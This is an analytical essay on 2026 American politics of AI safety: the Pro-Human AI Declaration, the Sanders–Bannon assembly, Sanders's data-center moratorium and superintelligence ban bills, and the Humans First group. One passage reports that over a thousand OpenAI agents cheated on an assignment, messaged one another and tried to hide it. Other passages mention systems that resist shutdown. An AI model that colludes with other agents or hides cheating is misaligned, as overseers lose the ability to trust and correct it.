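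Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, gave a political reason. Some of the institute's former colleagues now ran large corporations that were racing one another. The US government, the only body that might have controlled them, was backing them under Trump. If neither companies nor officials would listen to experts, another expert letter would accomplish little, and the institute needed groups whose members vote.

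The separation from industry is incomplete. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has since signed the Declaration. Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* notes that Weingarten's union received $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the money softened the text, which threatens executives with prosecution, but critics of the safety movement's funding could raise the same complaint about the teachers' union.

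### The 33 principles

The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. Its principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. Under the declaration, companies would have to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. Executives could face "criminal penalties" for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. AI systems could not have legal personhood.

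Another principle forbids designs that allow AI systems to "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". On a strict reading, this would stop work leading companies were already doing. Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who worried in September about AI's "growing ability to build the next generation" of itself. Amodei wanted companies to pursue this very carefully, if at all.

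The Declaration repeats the 2025 statement's demand to prohibit superintelligence, with one small change. The statement required a consensus that development "will be done" safely, while the Declaration requires a consensus that it "can be done" safely. The new condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists without expecting rival companies to use it.

According to the institute, signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles, so an organisation can sign without accepting every line. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the country's largest union federation, used the same word in its own statement and added eight demands about work, starting with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining. It also wrote that AI has limitations and does not supersede workers' knowledge and experience, but it did not mention superintelligence.

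The unions had reason to add something, because none of the 33 principles gives workers a right to bargain over AI. None mentions discrimination, the subject that nearly defeated Idaho's bill on court software. The principles also avoid China, treaties, preemption and data centers. They call for "independent oversight" but do not name a body to provide it. By leaving these subjects out, the drafters avoided most of the partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified, but they also postponed the disputes.

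To find out whether voters agreed, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters in February. *New Poll* (2026) asked them to choose between opposing statements, and 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. On a separate question, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. Neither question mentioned the possibility of falling behind other countries, which divided Americans in Politico's poll.

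In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) announced that the institute would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute may urge voters to care about AI but may not campaign for candidates.

By the time the Declaration's website listed Suleyman as a signatory, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed. The individuals included Bannon, Beck, Bengio, Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

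### The assembly on September 15

The Pro-Human Assembly took place during a tense week. Researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and the day before the assembly Trump had called the danger a hoax. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported an audience of nearly 300. The audience included parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

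Sanders argued that the public had had almost no say in a technology that was changing the world. He said technology leaders were making the decisions for profit and Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. He feared that AI would escape human control and compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons. He promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the Declaration's conditional prohibition. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping at their summit the following week. Scripps News quoted him demanding "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry".

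Bannon spoke directly after him and agreed about the industry's power. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that Americans will no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". He accused the companies of hiding the danger of their products and of wanting rules to protect them from competitors. But he also told the audience "We're not doomers", and he thought AI could be a great technology.

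Bannon's remedies were nearly the opposite of Sanders's. He wanted to "quarantine" everything connected with AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He also thought Congress would take too long: "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action". An executive order is quick, which is an advantage if the danger is close, but it could prove as short-lived as Biden's, and Bannon was relying on a president who had just denied the danger. His position is also hard to reconcile with the Declaration he signed, under which decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support and not "unilateral corporate or government decree".

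A treaty and a quarantine are not strictly incompatible. The United States could restrict chip exports to put pressure on China while negotiating, and inspectors could use chip sales records to check whether each side was complying. Expelling Chinese researchers and ending all exchange of knowledge would make such cooperation much harder. Postponing domestic rules until the United States has completely separated from China could also delay them for years.

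In CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*, Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, said his constituents complained about the noise of data centers and worried about competing with them for water. Their deeper fear, he said, was what AI would mean for their children and communities. Republican friends who favour free enterprise had "scolded" him, and he disagreed with Trump's view that a strong president was protection enough. He also suspected that AI executives who asked for regulation wanted a monopoly.

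Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, spoke just before Roy and treated the arms race itself as the problem. He recalled the Cold War and said that Americans, Soviets and Chinese were all human. Later that day, Bannon made a nationalist case for restraint to the same audience.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had doomed the moratorium, also spoke at the assembly. Five days later she published an opinion article, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026). She opened with Coxon's warning about losing control of AI and with the Hugging Face break-in before turning to child abuse, musicians' voices and electricity bills. Her use of the break-in fits conservatives' reactions to it in Engagious' focus groups. She still wanted America to win "the global race for AI supremacy" and called for "one rulebook" from Congress.

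Labour leaders who joined the assembly were concerned about AI in workplaces and schools. Before the event, Weingarten told Axios that politicians had to make safety "as important as innovation". She praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that prevents companies from training AI on students' data. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, had complained in April about employers who use AI to monitor workers or fire them by app, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay.

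The clergy on the programme included Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The next day, the Catholic bishops created a task force on AI. Angelus News quotes the task force's chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú, as saying that technology can be good when it assists people in their work and supports their dignity. More than a dozen bishops then visited members of Congress to ask for AI safeguards and laws to protect children online. The bishops rely less than Sanders on forecasts about superintelligence, and they are more open to the technology.

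| Issue | Agreement | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate power | Strong | Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn and Roy all distrust the companies or their leaders |
| Human control | Strong | Sanders and Blackburn fear losing control; Bannon and Weingarten signed a demand to keep it |
| Liability | Broad | The Declaration makes developers liable; Bannon says companies want to pass their risks on to the public |
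| Who should act | Split | Sanders, Casar and Blackburn look to Congress; Bannon wants executive action first |
| China | Split | Sanders wants a treaty; Bannon wants to cut China off; Blackburn wants to win the race |
| Superintelligence | Split | Sanders wants a permanent ban; Declaration signatories back a conditional one; Blackburn proposes rules under which development continues |

### Whether the allies have acted together

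Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April that on no other issue were Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing". One test of that claim is whether left and right have done anything together that required a sacrifice, such as lobbying for a law that neither side would have written alone.

Blackburn's draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, comes closest. Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) names the Institute for Family Studies as a supporter, along with Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other groups from the New Orleans guest list. Daniel Colson, now at the AI Policy Network, praised its provisions for testing advanced systems and collecting reports of loss of control. Conservative family groups and safety advocates were therefore backing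 the same bill. The American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America, which had both signed the Declaration, are not on the published list of supporters, though that list is incomplete. The bill also deals with preemption, which is a sensitive subject for unions. In Mueller's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, Shuler says that state legislatures are "really where the game is".

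There are also disagreements within the left. Shuler, Weingarten and the president of the United Auto Workers appeared with Sanders in April, when he renewed his call to pause AI development until displaced workers have a safety net. But when Mueller asked Shuler in June whether she would support a data center moratorium, one of Sanders's main proposals, she said no. Construction unions want the work of building data centers.

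In March 2026 the institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These services are useful, but they do not require Florida to restrain the companies that build frontier models.

The assembly did not produce a common bill. Eight days later Sanders and Casar unveiled their ban, which PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described as the work of two leading progressives. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Lori Trahan, who also spoke at the assembly, had a bipartisan bill with Jay Obernolte, but they had introduced it in July. She told reporters that Trump's statements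 made it harder for her Republican colleagues to act.

Some critics think such alliances are harmful. Spitfire News, writing about Joe Allen's group Humans First, argued that people with opposite views of how the world should work may support a bill for incompatible reasons. Its example was Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act. It accused her of strongly implying that the bill's real aim was to stop children from becoming transgender by limiting what they can read online. It also reported that organisers at a Humans First meeting encouraged people who feared mass surveillance to support laws that would probably require it. The Declaration has the same problem because it promises both child protection and privacy, but a company cannot treat children differently without finding out who is a child.

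This is the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson and colleagues warned about. The organisers answer that agreement has to begin somewhere. Participants kept telling Javorsky that they would not "have the luxury of debating" their other disputes if they got AI wrong. Weingarten argued that her union could not put enough pressure on legislators on its own, but could make them nervous together with churches and allies on the right. "And you start with a statement of principles", she told Nguyen. Allen hoped the text would inspire a movement and thought no amount of money or media could engineer one.

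That answer is reasonable for a group that wants to put AI on the political agenda. The New Orleans participants wrote a joint text, and conservatives at the assembly took some political risk by publicly contradicting their own president. The answer works less well for a group that wants a law, because legislators have to choose between a treaty and a quarantine, or at least decide which comes first.

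The parties were also moving apart. An Economist article in the Hindustan Times noted that the Democratic leaders in both chambers wanted urgent action, while the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thought companies should police themselves. Weingarten hoped that Democratic politicians would take up AI safety and win votes with it. Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic backs, predicted that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 would support some kind of pause. If he is right, Republican signatories will find it harder to argue that the cause is nonpartisan.

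Carson thought supporters of federal rules might have to compromise on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. The Declaration's signatories asked for all three. A narrow bill might suit the safety researchers. But Megan Garcia, a speaker at the assembly whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Axios "we don't trade lives" and said parents would not give up a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act for a bad AI law.

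## Sanders's bills and the opposition to data centers

Bernie Sanders had begun putting his case for restraint into bills months before he spoke at the assembly. In March 2026 he proposed halting the construction of AI data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. In September he proposed banning superintelligence. Both bills combine the left's old argument about ownership with the AI safety field's argument about losing control.

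### From ownership to extinction

The left-populist argument starts from the fact that a few companies and their largest shareholders control the most advanced AI. If AI and robots can do most jobs, these owners will need far fewer workers, so workers will gain little by threatening to strike or quit. The owners would keep the income that used to go to wages. They could spend it on lobbying and elections, and use AI to watch everyone else. People would still vote, but they would have little say over the economy. This could happen even if AI stays under human control, and the outcome is arguably worst if AI does exactly what its owners want.

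Sanders has also warned that humans could lose control of AI. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an opinion article from his office, he raises this as one question among several. He recalls HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and reports that Geoffrey Hinton told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. By September, loss of control had become his main point. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office promises to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

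Owners can use AI to dominate everyone else only if they can control it, and if nobody can control it, the owners lose too. Sanders doesn't need to know which will happen, since the public would suffer either way and had no say, but the two dangers need different remedies. In June, according to the Associated Press, he introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund, to be financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund could share out the gains from AI, but it would not make an advanced system easier to control. A publicly owned company could lose control of one as easily as a private company could.

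### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) opens with statements by or about ten prominent people, most of them technology executives. It gives the net worth of five of them, about $1.6 trillion in total. In these statements, Larry Ellison of Oracle predicts that constant recording will keep citizens on their best behaviour, and Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%.

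The bill would ban building or upgrading an "artificial intelligence data center", including projects already under way. A site counts as one if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly what 16,000 American homes use, and has either liquid cooling or enough power for at least 20 kilowatts per rack of servers. This second test would cover buildings designed for the dense, hot chips used for AI, whatever the owner says the building is for, and probably some scientific computing centers too.

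The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the industry's wealth with the public and setting policies "to prevent job displacement". Any data center built afterwards would have to create union jobs, take no subsidies and avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and nearby communities could reject it.

When Congress does nothing now, companies can keep building, but under these conditions construction would stay frozen. Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could keep the freeze in place. Supporters want this pressure on the industry. Opponents can fairly reply that no law could ensure that AI displaces nobody, so the freeze might never end.

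The bill contains no fines or prison terms. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including its finances, noise, wages, and water and energy use. To check the information, the secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

Critics of such a freeze expect companies to build abroad instead. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Since Congress would not yet have passed those laws, the ban would probably cover nearly every country at first, including close allies. It could slow foreign construction as long as other countries depend on American chips. But it would also give them a strong reason to make their own, and it would not affect the hardware they already have.

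Sanders introduced the bill with no cosponsors. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had led the attempt to suspend state AI laws.

### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the second bill on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. A summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

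The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times called the definition vague. The conservative site Townhall warned in *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) that it could cover familiar technologies that outperform people only at narrow tasks. But the definition's phrase "broad range" excludes such tools, for example a chess program or a calculator.

The definition is harder to apply to more general systems. Frontier models in 2026 already match skilled people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many tasks make a broad range. A prosecutor could argue that companies already sell superintelligence, while a company could argue that no system qualifies as long as people remain better at something. The Associated Press described the bill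 as covering systems that exceed human ability, a higher bar than matching it. The September 3 announcement also extended the ban to systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", whereas under the summary, regulators would supervise the removal of such abilities.

Legislators can write more exact definitions. A House bill described in the Hindustan Times would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. Officials would still have to predict whether a model would cause that much harm.

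The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and started reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and, if it found a superintelligence, supervise its destruction. The pause and the monitoring are more likely to prevent a disaster than trying to destroy a superintelligence after it has been built, because a system able to disempower humanity might also be able to prevent its own destruction.

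People who break or try to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business.

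Such severe penalties make the definition even more important. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a researcher could commit the offence unknowingly. The department could reduce this problem by setting measurable limits in advance, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, but that cap would miss a smaller model that became dangerous through better methods.

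Some people in the industry supported the bill despite the language about oligarchs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements show that a populist can keep some support among technical workers when he asks for something that worried engineers already want, though they are too few to show what most AI researchers think.

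Sanders also used evidence that interests both engineers and the populist right. His office quoted messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another around the time of the Hugging Face break-in, including "We should obey collective". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to an assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. The concealment is better evidence of a control problem than the eerie wording, which doesn't show that the agents had any aim beyond finishing their task.

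The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026) repeated the messages for conservative readers and said the bill might please critics of AI. But it warned that the proposal "may end up being a classic case of bloated leftism", and noted that Sanders's solution was regulation. The conservatives in Engagious' focus groups similarly accepted particular safeguards but distrusted bureaucracy.

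The sponsors answer the objection about China by proposing an international ban, which American officials would pursue through treaties, work with allies and export controls. Sanders cited Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty shows that rivals can agree, but Reagan did not give up American weapons before the talks. The Sanders bill would stop American developers as soon as it became law, when the treaty was still only a goal. House Speaker Mike Johnson feared that even hasty regulation could lose the race to China, so it would be hard to persuade Republicans to stop American developers before a treaty existed.

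The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Some less drastic bills had sponsors from both parties. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act of July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous systems, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. Sanders was looking beyond the current Congress, saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now", according to Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Both of his bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. He could reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities, but Trump could veto them.

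### What ControlAI contributed

On September 8 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a similar bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo 2026), an article in TIME, reported that ControlAI had written the British bill and "consulted on" the American one. ControlAI is a London campaign group that wants superintelligence prohibited worldwide. WIRED also reported that ControlAI had drafted the British bill, and that the investor Jaan Tallinn supports the group.

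Townhall relayed both reports on the day of the assembly and asked who was "really shaping America's AI policy". It also reproduced social media posts by the writer Sayer Ji, who claimed that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London". Ji pointed out that both bills, like ControlAI's policy plan, combine a national ban, an authority that decides which systems the ban covers, and a push for a global treaty.

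The resemblance supports TIME's report that ControlAI was a consultant, but it doesn't show that the group wrote the American bill, and differences between the two bills suggest it didn't. The British bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Its definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. Sanders and Casar include a similar test but add the much broader one about matching human abilities.

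In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British radio station LBC, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that ControlAI shared a draft proposal with congressional offices in both parties. It would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. The Sanders bill is broader and would pause advanced AI in general, so its most disputed provisions probably did not come from ControlAI.

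Interest groups often help write bills, as the bail insurers' trade association did in Idaho. But Sanders's announcement did not mention ControlAI, so Townhall could present the group's role as a secret. Ji also emphasized the ties between Anthropic and Tallinn, who led an early investment round in the company and is an observer on its board. The bill would end Anthropic's most ambitious work, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to enrich the company, although a pause could protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

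ControlAI calls itself strictly non-partisan and has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their elected officials supporting a prohibition. In Britain it found sponsors in several parties, but the American bill it advised on came from two progressives, and a conservative site could then describe the idea as both foreign and left-wing.

### Why towns oppose data centers

Far more people turn out to oppose data centers than to oppose superintelligence. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the largest AI safety protest in American history, which brought about 200 people to San Francisco on March 21, 2026. Six months earlier, hundreds had attended a single planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a place of about 8,000 people, over a developer's plan for a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. The commission usually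 had an audience of about three. More than a hundred people spoke against the data center, and the meeting ran past two in the morning.

Dan Bonello, who organised against the Howell project, said the opponents ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers. "It's not political", he told a local newspaper. Conservatives have led some data center protests elsewhere, and Axios noted that Sanders and Bannon are on the same side of the issue.

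Voters confirmed this opposition on November 3, 2026, when 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot in 10 states, by CNBC's count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results overstate hostility nationwide. Even so, they are consistent with the October poll, in which most Americans opposed a new data center near them.

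Opponents mostly cite electricity bills, water and air pollution. In a poll reported by the Associated Press, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. The complaint about electricity is one of the stronger ones, because data centers use a great deal of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines and equipment on to all their customers. Senator Hawley said people in Missouri were very worried about rising bills. Microsoft and other companies have promised not to pass on such costs.

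### The water argument

Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and an analysis by the energy publication Heatmap found that water was the most common reason for local opposition in press reports. But Understanding AI agrees with the safety advocates who call the issue greatly exaggerated, because factories, farms and leisure use much more water than data centers.

National figures support the sceptics. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in all of 2023. Farmers withdrew 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. The two figures measure slightly different things, since some irrigation water flows back into rivers. But even if data centers now use five times as much as in 2023, they would directly use less in a year than farms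 withdraw in a day. Power stations used another 211 billion gallons to supply the data centers, which brings the 2023 total to about two days of irrigation.

A rough calculation suggests that one data center could still more than double a small town's demand for water. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and some centers remove the heat by evaporating water, which takes about 2.4 million joules per kilogram. A center that draws 100 megawatts and removes all its heat this way would evaporate about 42 kilograms a second, or roughly 950,000 gallons a day. The average American uses about 82 gallons a day at home, so 8,000 people, the population of Howell Township, use about 650,000 gallons.

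But some data centers instead circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and cool it with outside air, which uses very little water but often more electricity. People in a dry county with a shrinking aquifer have good reason to ask which system a company will install, but the calculation does not support the claim that AI is draining the country's water.

Safety advocates who repeat the national claim anyway may lose the technical audience, which can check the numbers and may then doubt their less familiar claims about loss of control. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI is an existential risk, went to a London protest in February 2026 that a safety group and a left-leaning group had organised together. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and did not want to support what he saw as a general campaign against big technology companies. He accepted alliances between groups that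 disagree, but he didn't feel that the other group was cooperating with him.

The other risk for people who want to stop superintelligence is that the developer fixes the problem. If a town objects only to water use, the developer can install closed-loop cooling, satisfy the town and train the same models in the same building.

After the 2025 moratorium fight, Mowshowitz defended opponents who raise every honest objection to a bad bill. His defence doesn't cover objections the speaker believes are false. Advocates can honestly support a community's right to refuse a data center without endorsing every reason its residents give. Sanders's data center moratorium bill does roughly this. It would let communities reject projects and would make operators' water use public, but its findings don't mention water.

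### Whether blocking construction slows frontier AI

If a company needs five sites and has twenty suitable counties to choose from, opponents could win in fifteen and the company could still build everything it planned. It would lose some time and might pay more for land or power, but it would train the same models. A state moratorium, such as the one Maine legislators took up, blocks more sites at once, but companies can still go to another state.

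Local victories could have a larger effect if they became common. Few places have enough land, electricity and fast network connections for the largest centers, and each refusal makes the remaining places more valuable. A company that found fewer willing counties than it needed would have to delay a site, build abroad or manage with less computing power. The November results make such a shortage more plausible, but 41 local measures are far too few to create one in a country with more than 3,000 counties.

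A national halt would leave companies no other state to build in, and export controls would make it harder to move abroad. Developers could still train models in their existing data centers, divert computers from serving customers to research, or find methods that need less computing. The moratorium bill would therefore limit the growth of computing power without limiting what developers do with it. The superintelligence ban addresses development directly, but it has no local base of support like the crowd in Howell.

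Local opponents also do not target frontier AI specifically. A data center that runs customer service chatbots can be as loud and use as much power as one that trains a frontier model, but blocking the chatbot center does almost nothing for safety. Understanding AI doubts that people will stay involved in the wider debate once they have stopped a project near their homes. Sanders's bills offer those who do a national demand, but he would have to persuade people who joined to protect their wells and electricity bills that what a data center is used for matters wherever it is built.

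## Humans First, from safety nonprofit project to conservative movement

Sanders hopes that people who oppose a local data center will come to care about the dangers of advanced AI. By contrast, two employees of an AI safety nonprofit set up Humans First to build a mass movement around those dangers, and within six months it was organising protests against data centers. It also changed from a nonpartisan group into a conservative one, led by a well-known Trump supporter. Its critics call it astroturf, a campaign that presents itself as grassroots while hiding who organises or pays for it.

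### A group with two wings

By May 2025, Joe Allen, the *War Room* writer who thinks the AI industry is building a false god, was summing up his views as "Humans First". Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that in 2025 he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). By Allen's account, they started discussing a new organisation that summer. They all thought conservatives would turn against the AI industry if someone explained the issue to them.

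They disagreed about the danger. Allen has never been convinced that AI will destroy humanity, but he thought the safety researchers' warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement even if they were exaggerated. This made for an awkward partnership with people who want the public to believe those warnings, but it also means that Allen had his own reasons for joining.

Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026, the same month Allen attended the New Orleans meeting on the Pro-Human AI Declaration. NBC News, as quoted by Transformer, found that CAIS had "incubated" the group and given it a start-up loan, which the group would repay once it raised money from individual donors.

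Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group, with a left coalition led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, and a right coalition led by Amy Kremer. In Florida the group supported Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's permission for a child to open a companion chatbot account. Kremer took supporters to the office of the state's House speaker, who was refusing to hold a vote on the bill.

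By the time Spitfire News attended a town hall in a Manhattan church, the group had held nine that month. More than fifty people came, most of them apparently liberal. Allen sat at the back and did not speak. The three organisers who did speak all had backgrounds in left-wing campaigning. They wanted politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors, and they suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

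The attacks began almost immediately. Jordan Schachtel wrote in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in his newsletter The Dossier, that effective altruists had built Humans First to sell regulation, and eventually censorship, to the right. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until late March, repeated the accusation on X.

In April Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives and that Kremer would be its chair. The progressive staff were to form their own organisation. In Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said of the original plan, "In theory, it was a great idea," but she had found that left and right used different language and worked differently. She also told Transformer that supporters on either side would not trust leaders with formal ties to the other.

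Transformer concluded that the criticism had contributed significantly to the change, because critics such as Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen had influence with the president. Both explanations may be true. Once Sacks had called the group a front for effective altruists, an official partnership with progressives would have made it even harder for Kremer to win conservatives' trust.

Allen left over the split. He conceded that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream" but suggested he was still willing to pursue it.

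### Why the group recruited Kremer

People at CAIS had asked Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, and others in the safety field, who could lead the conservative half. Steinhauser suggested Kremer. Both were veterans of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He had been an organiser, and she had chaired a group that ran the movement's national bus tours. She later founded a super PAC and two women's organisations to support Trump. Steinhauser told Transformer that few people could inspire others to act, deal with the media and deliver a message as well as she could.

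Kremer's loyalty to Trump was just as useful. Conservatives who criticise the president's allies in the technology industry can expect to be accused of helping the Democrats, but that charge is hard to make against her. She thinks she can change Trump's mind: "I know the president can be moved on issues."

Kremer helped obtain the permit for the rally on January 6, 2021, after which Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack. She was a leading promoter of the false claim that Trump had won the 2020 election, and one of the first people to spread the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. Under her leadership, Humans First appointed Cathy Latham, who had signed papers falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020, as its Texas director. Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, objected to Transformer's description of such views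 as conspiracy theories and said Kremer merely had questions about voting irregularities.

Kremer's past has put off some people on both sides. Before a protest in New Jersey in July, several progressives emailed a local organiser with concerns about what else Humans First stood for, including its position on immigration raids and women's rights. Some free-market conservatives dislike Kremer too. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared her to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille.

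Nobody has measured how AI researchers react to Kremer, who is best known for refusing to accept the result of an election. Researchers who appear beside her can expect questions about that, which would be awkward because their argument for AI risk relies on people taking expert evidence seriously even when it is unwelcome.

### The letter to Trump

On May 15, 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 of his allies. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Miller and Michael Toscano, and two people who work for safety organisations, Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

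They asked the president for an executive order making testing mandatory. They also supported requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a potentially dangerous frontier model. They pointed out that the government already controls nuclear materials and certifies aircraft. The most powerful AI systems, they wrote, could now or soon help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

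Safety researchers had been making this argument for years, and the signatories put it in nationalist and populist terms. They wrote that "America First means American strength" and that "unelected elites" should not experiment on the public. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their view that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". They also listed election integrity among the things AI threatens, a point that is hard for Kremer to make to anyone outside the right.

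The White House was already arguing about the subject. Anthropic had recently restricted access to its new model, Mythos, because it was so good at hacking. Days before the letter became public, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, had suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had rebuked him. Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval.

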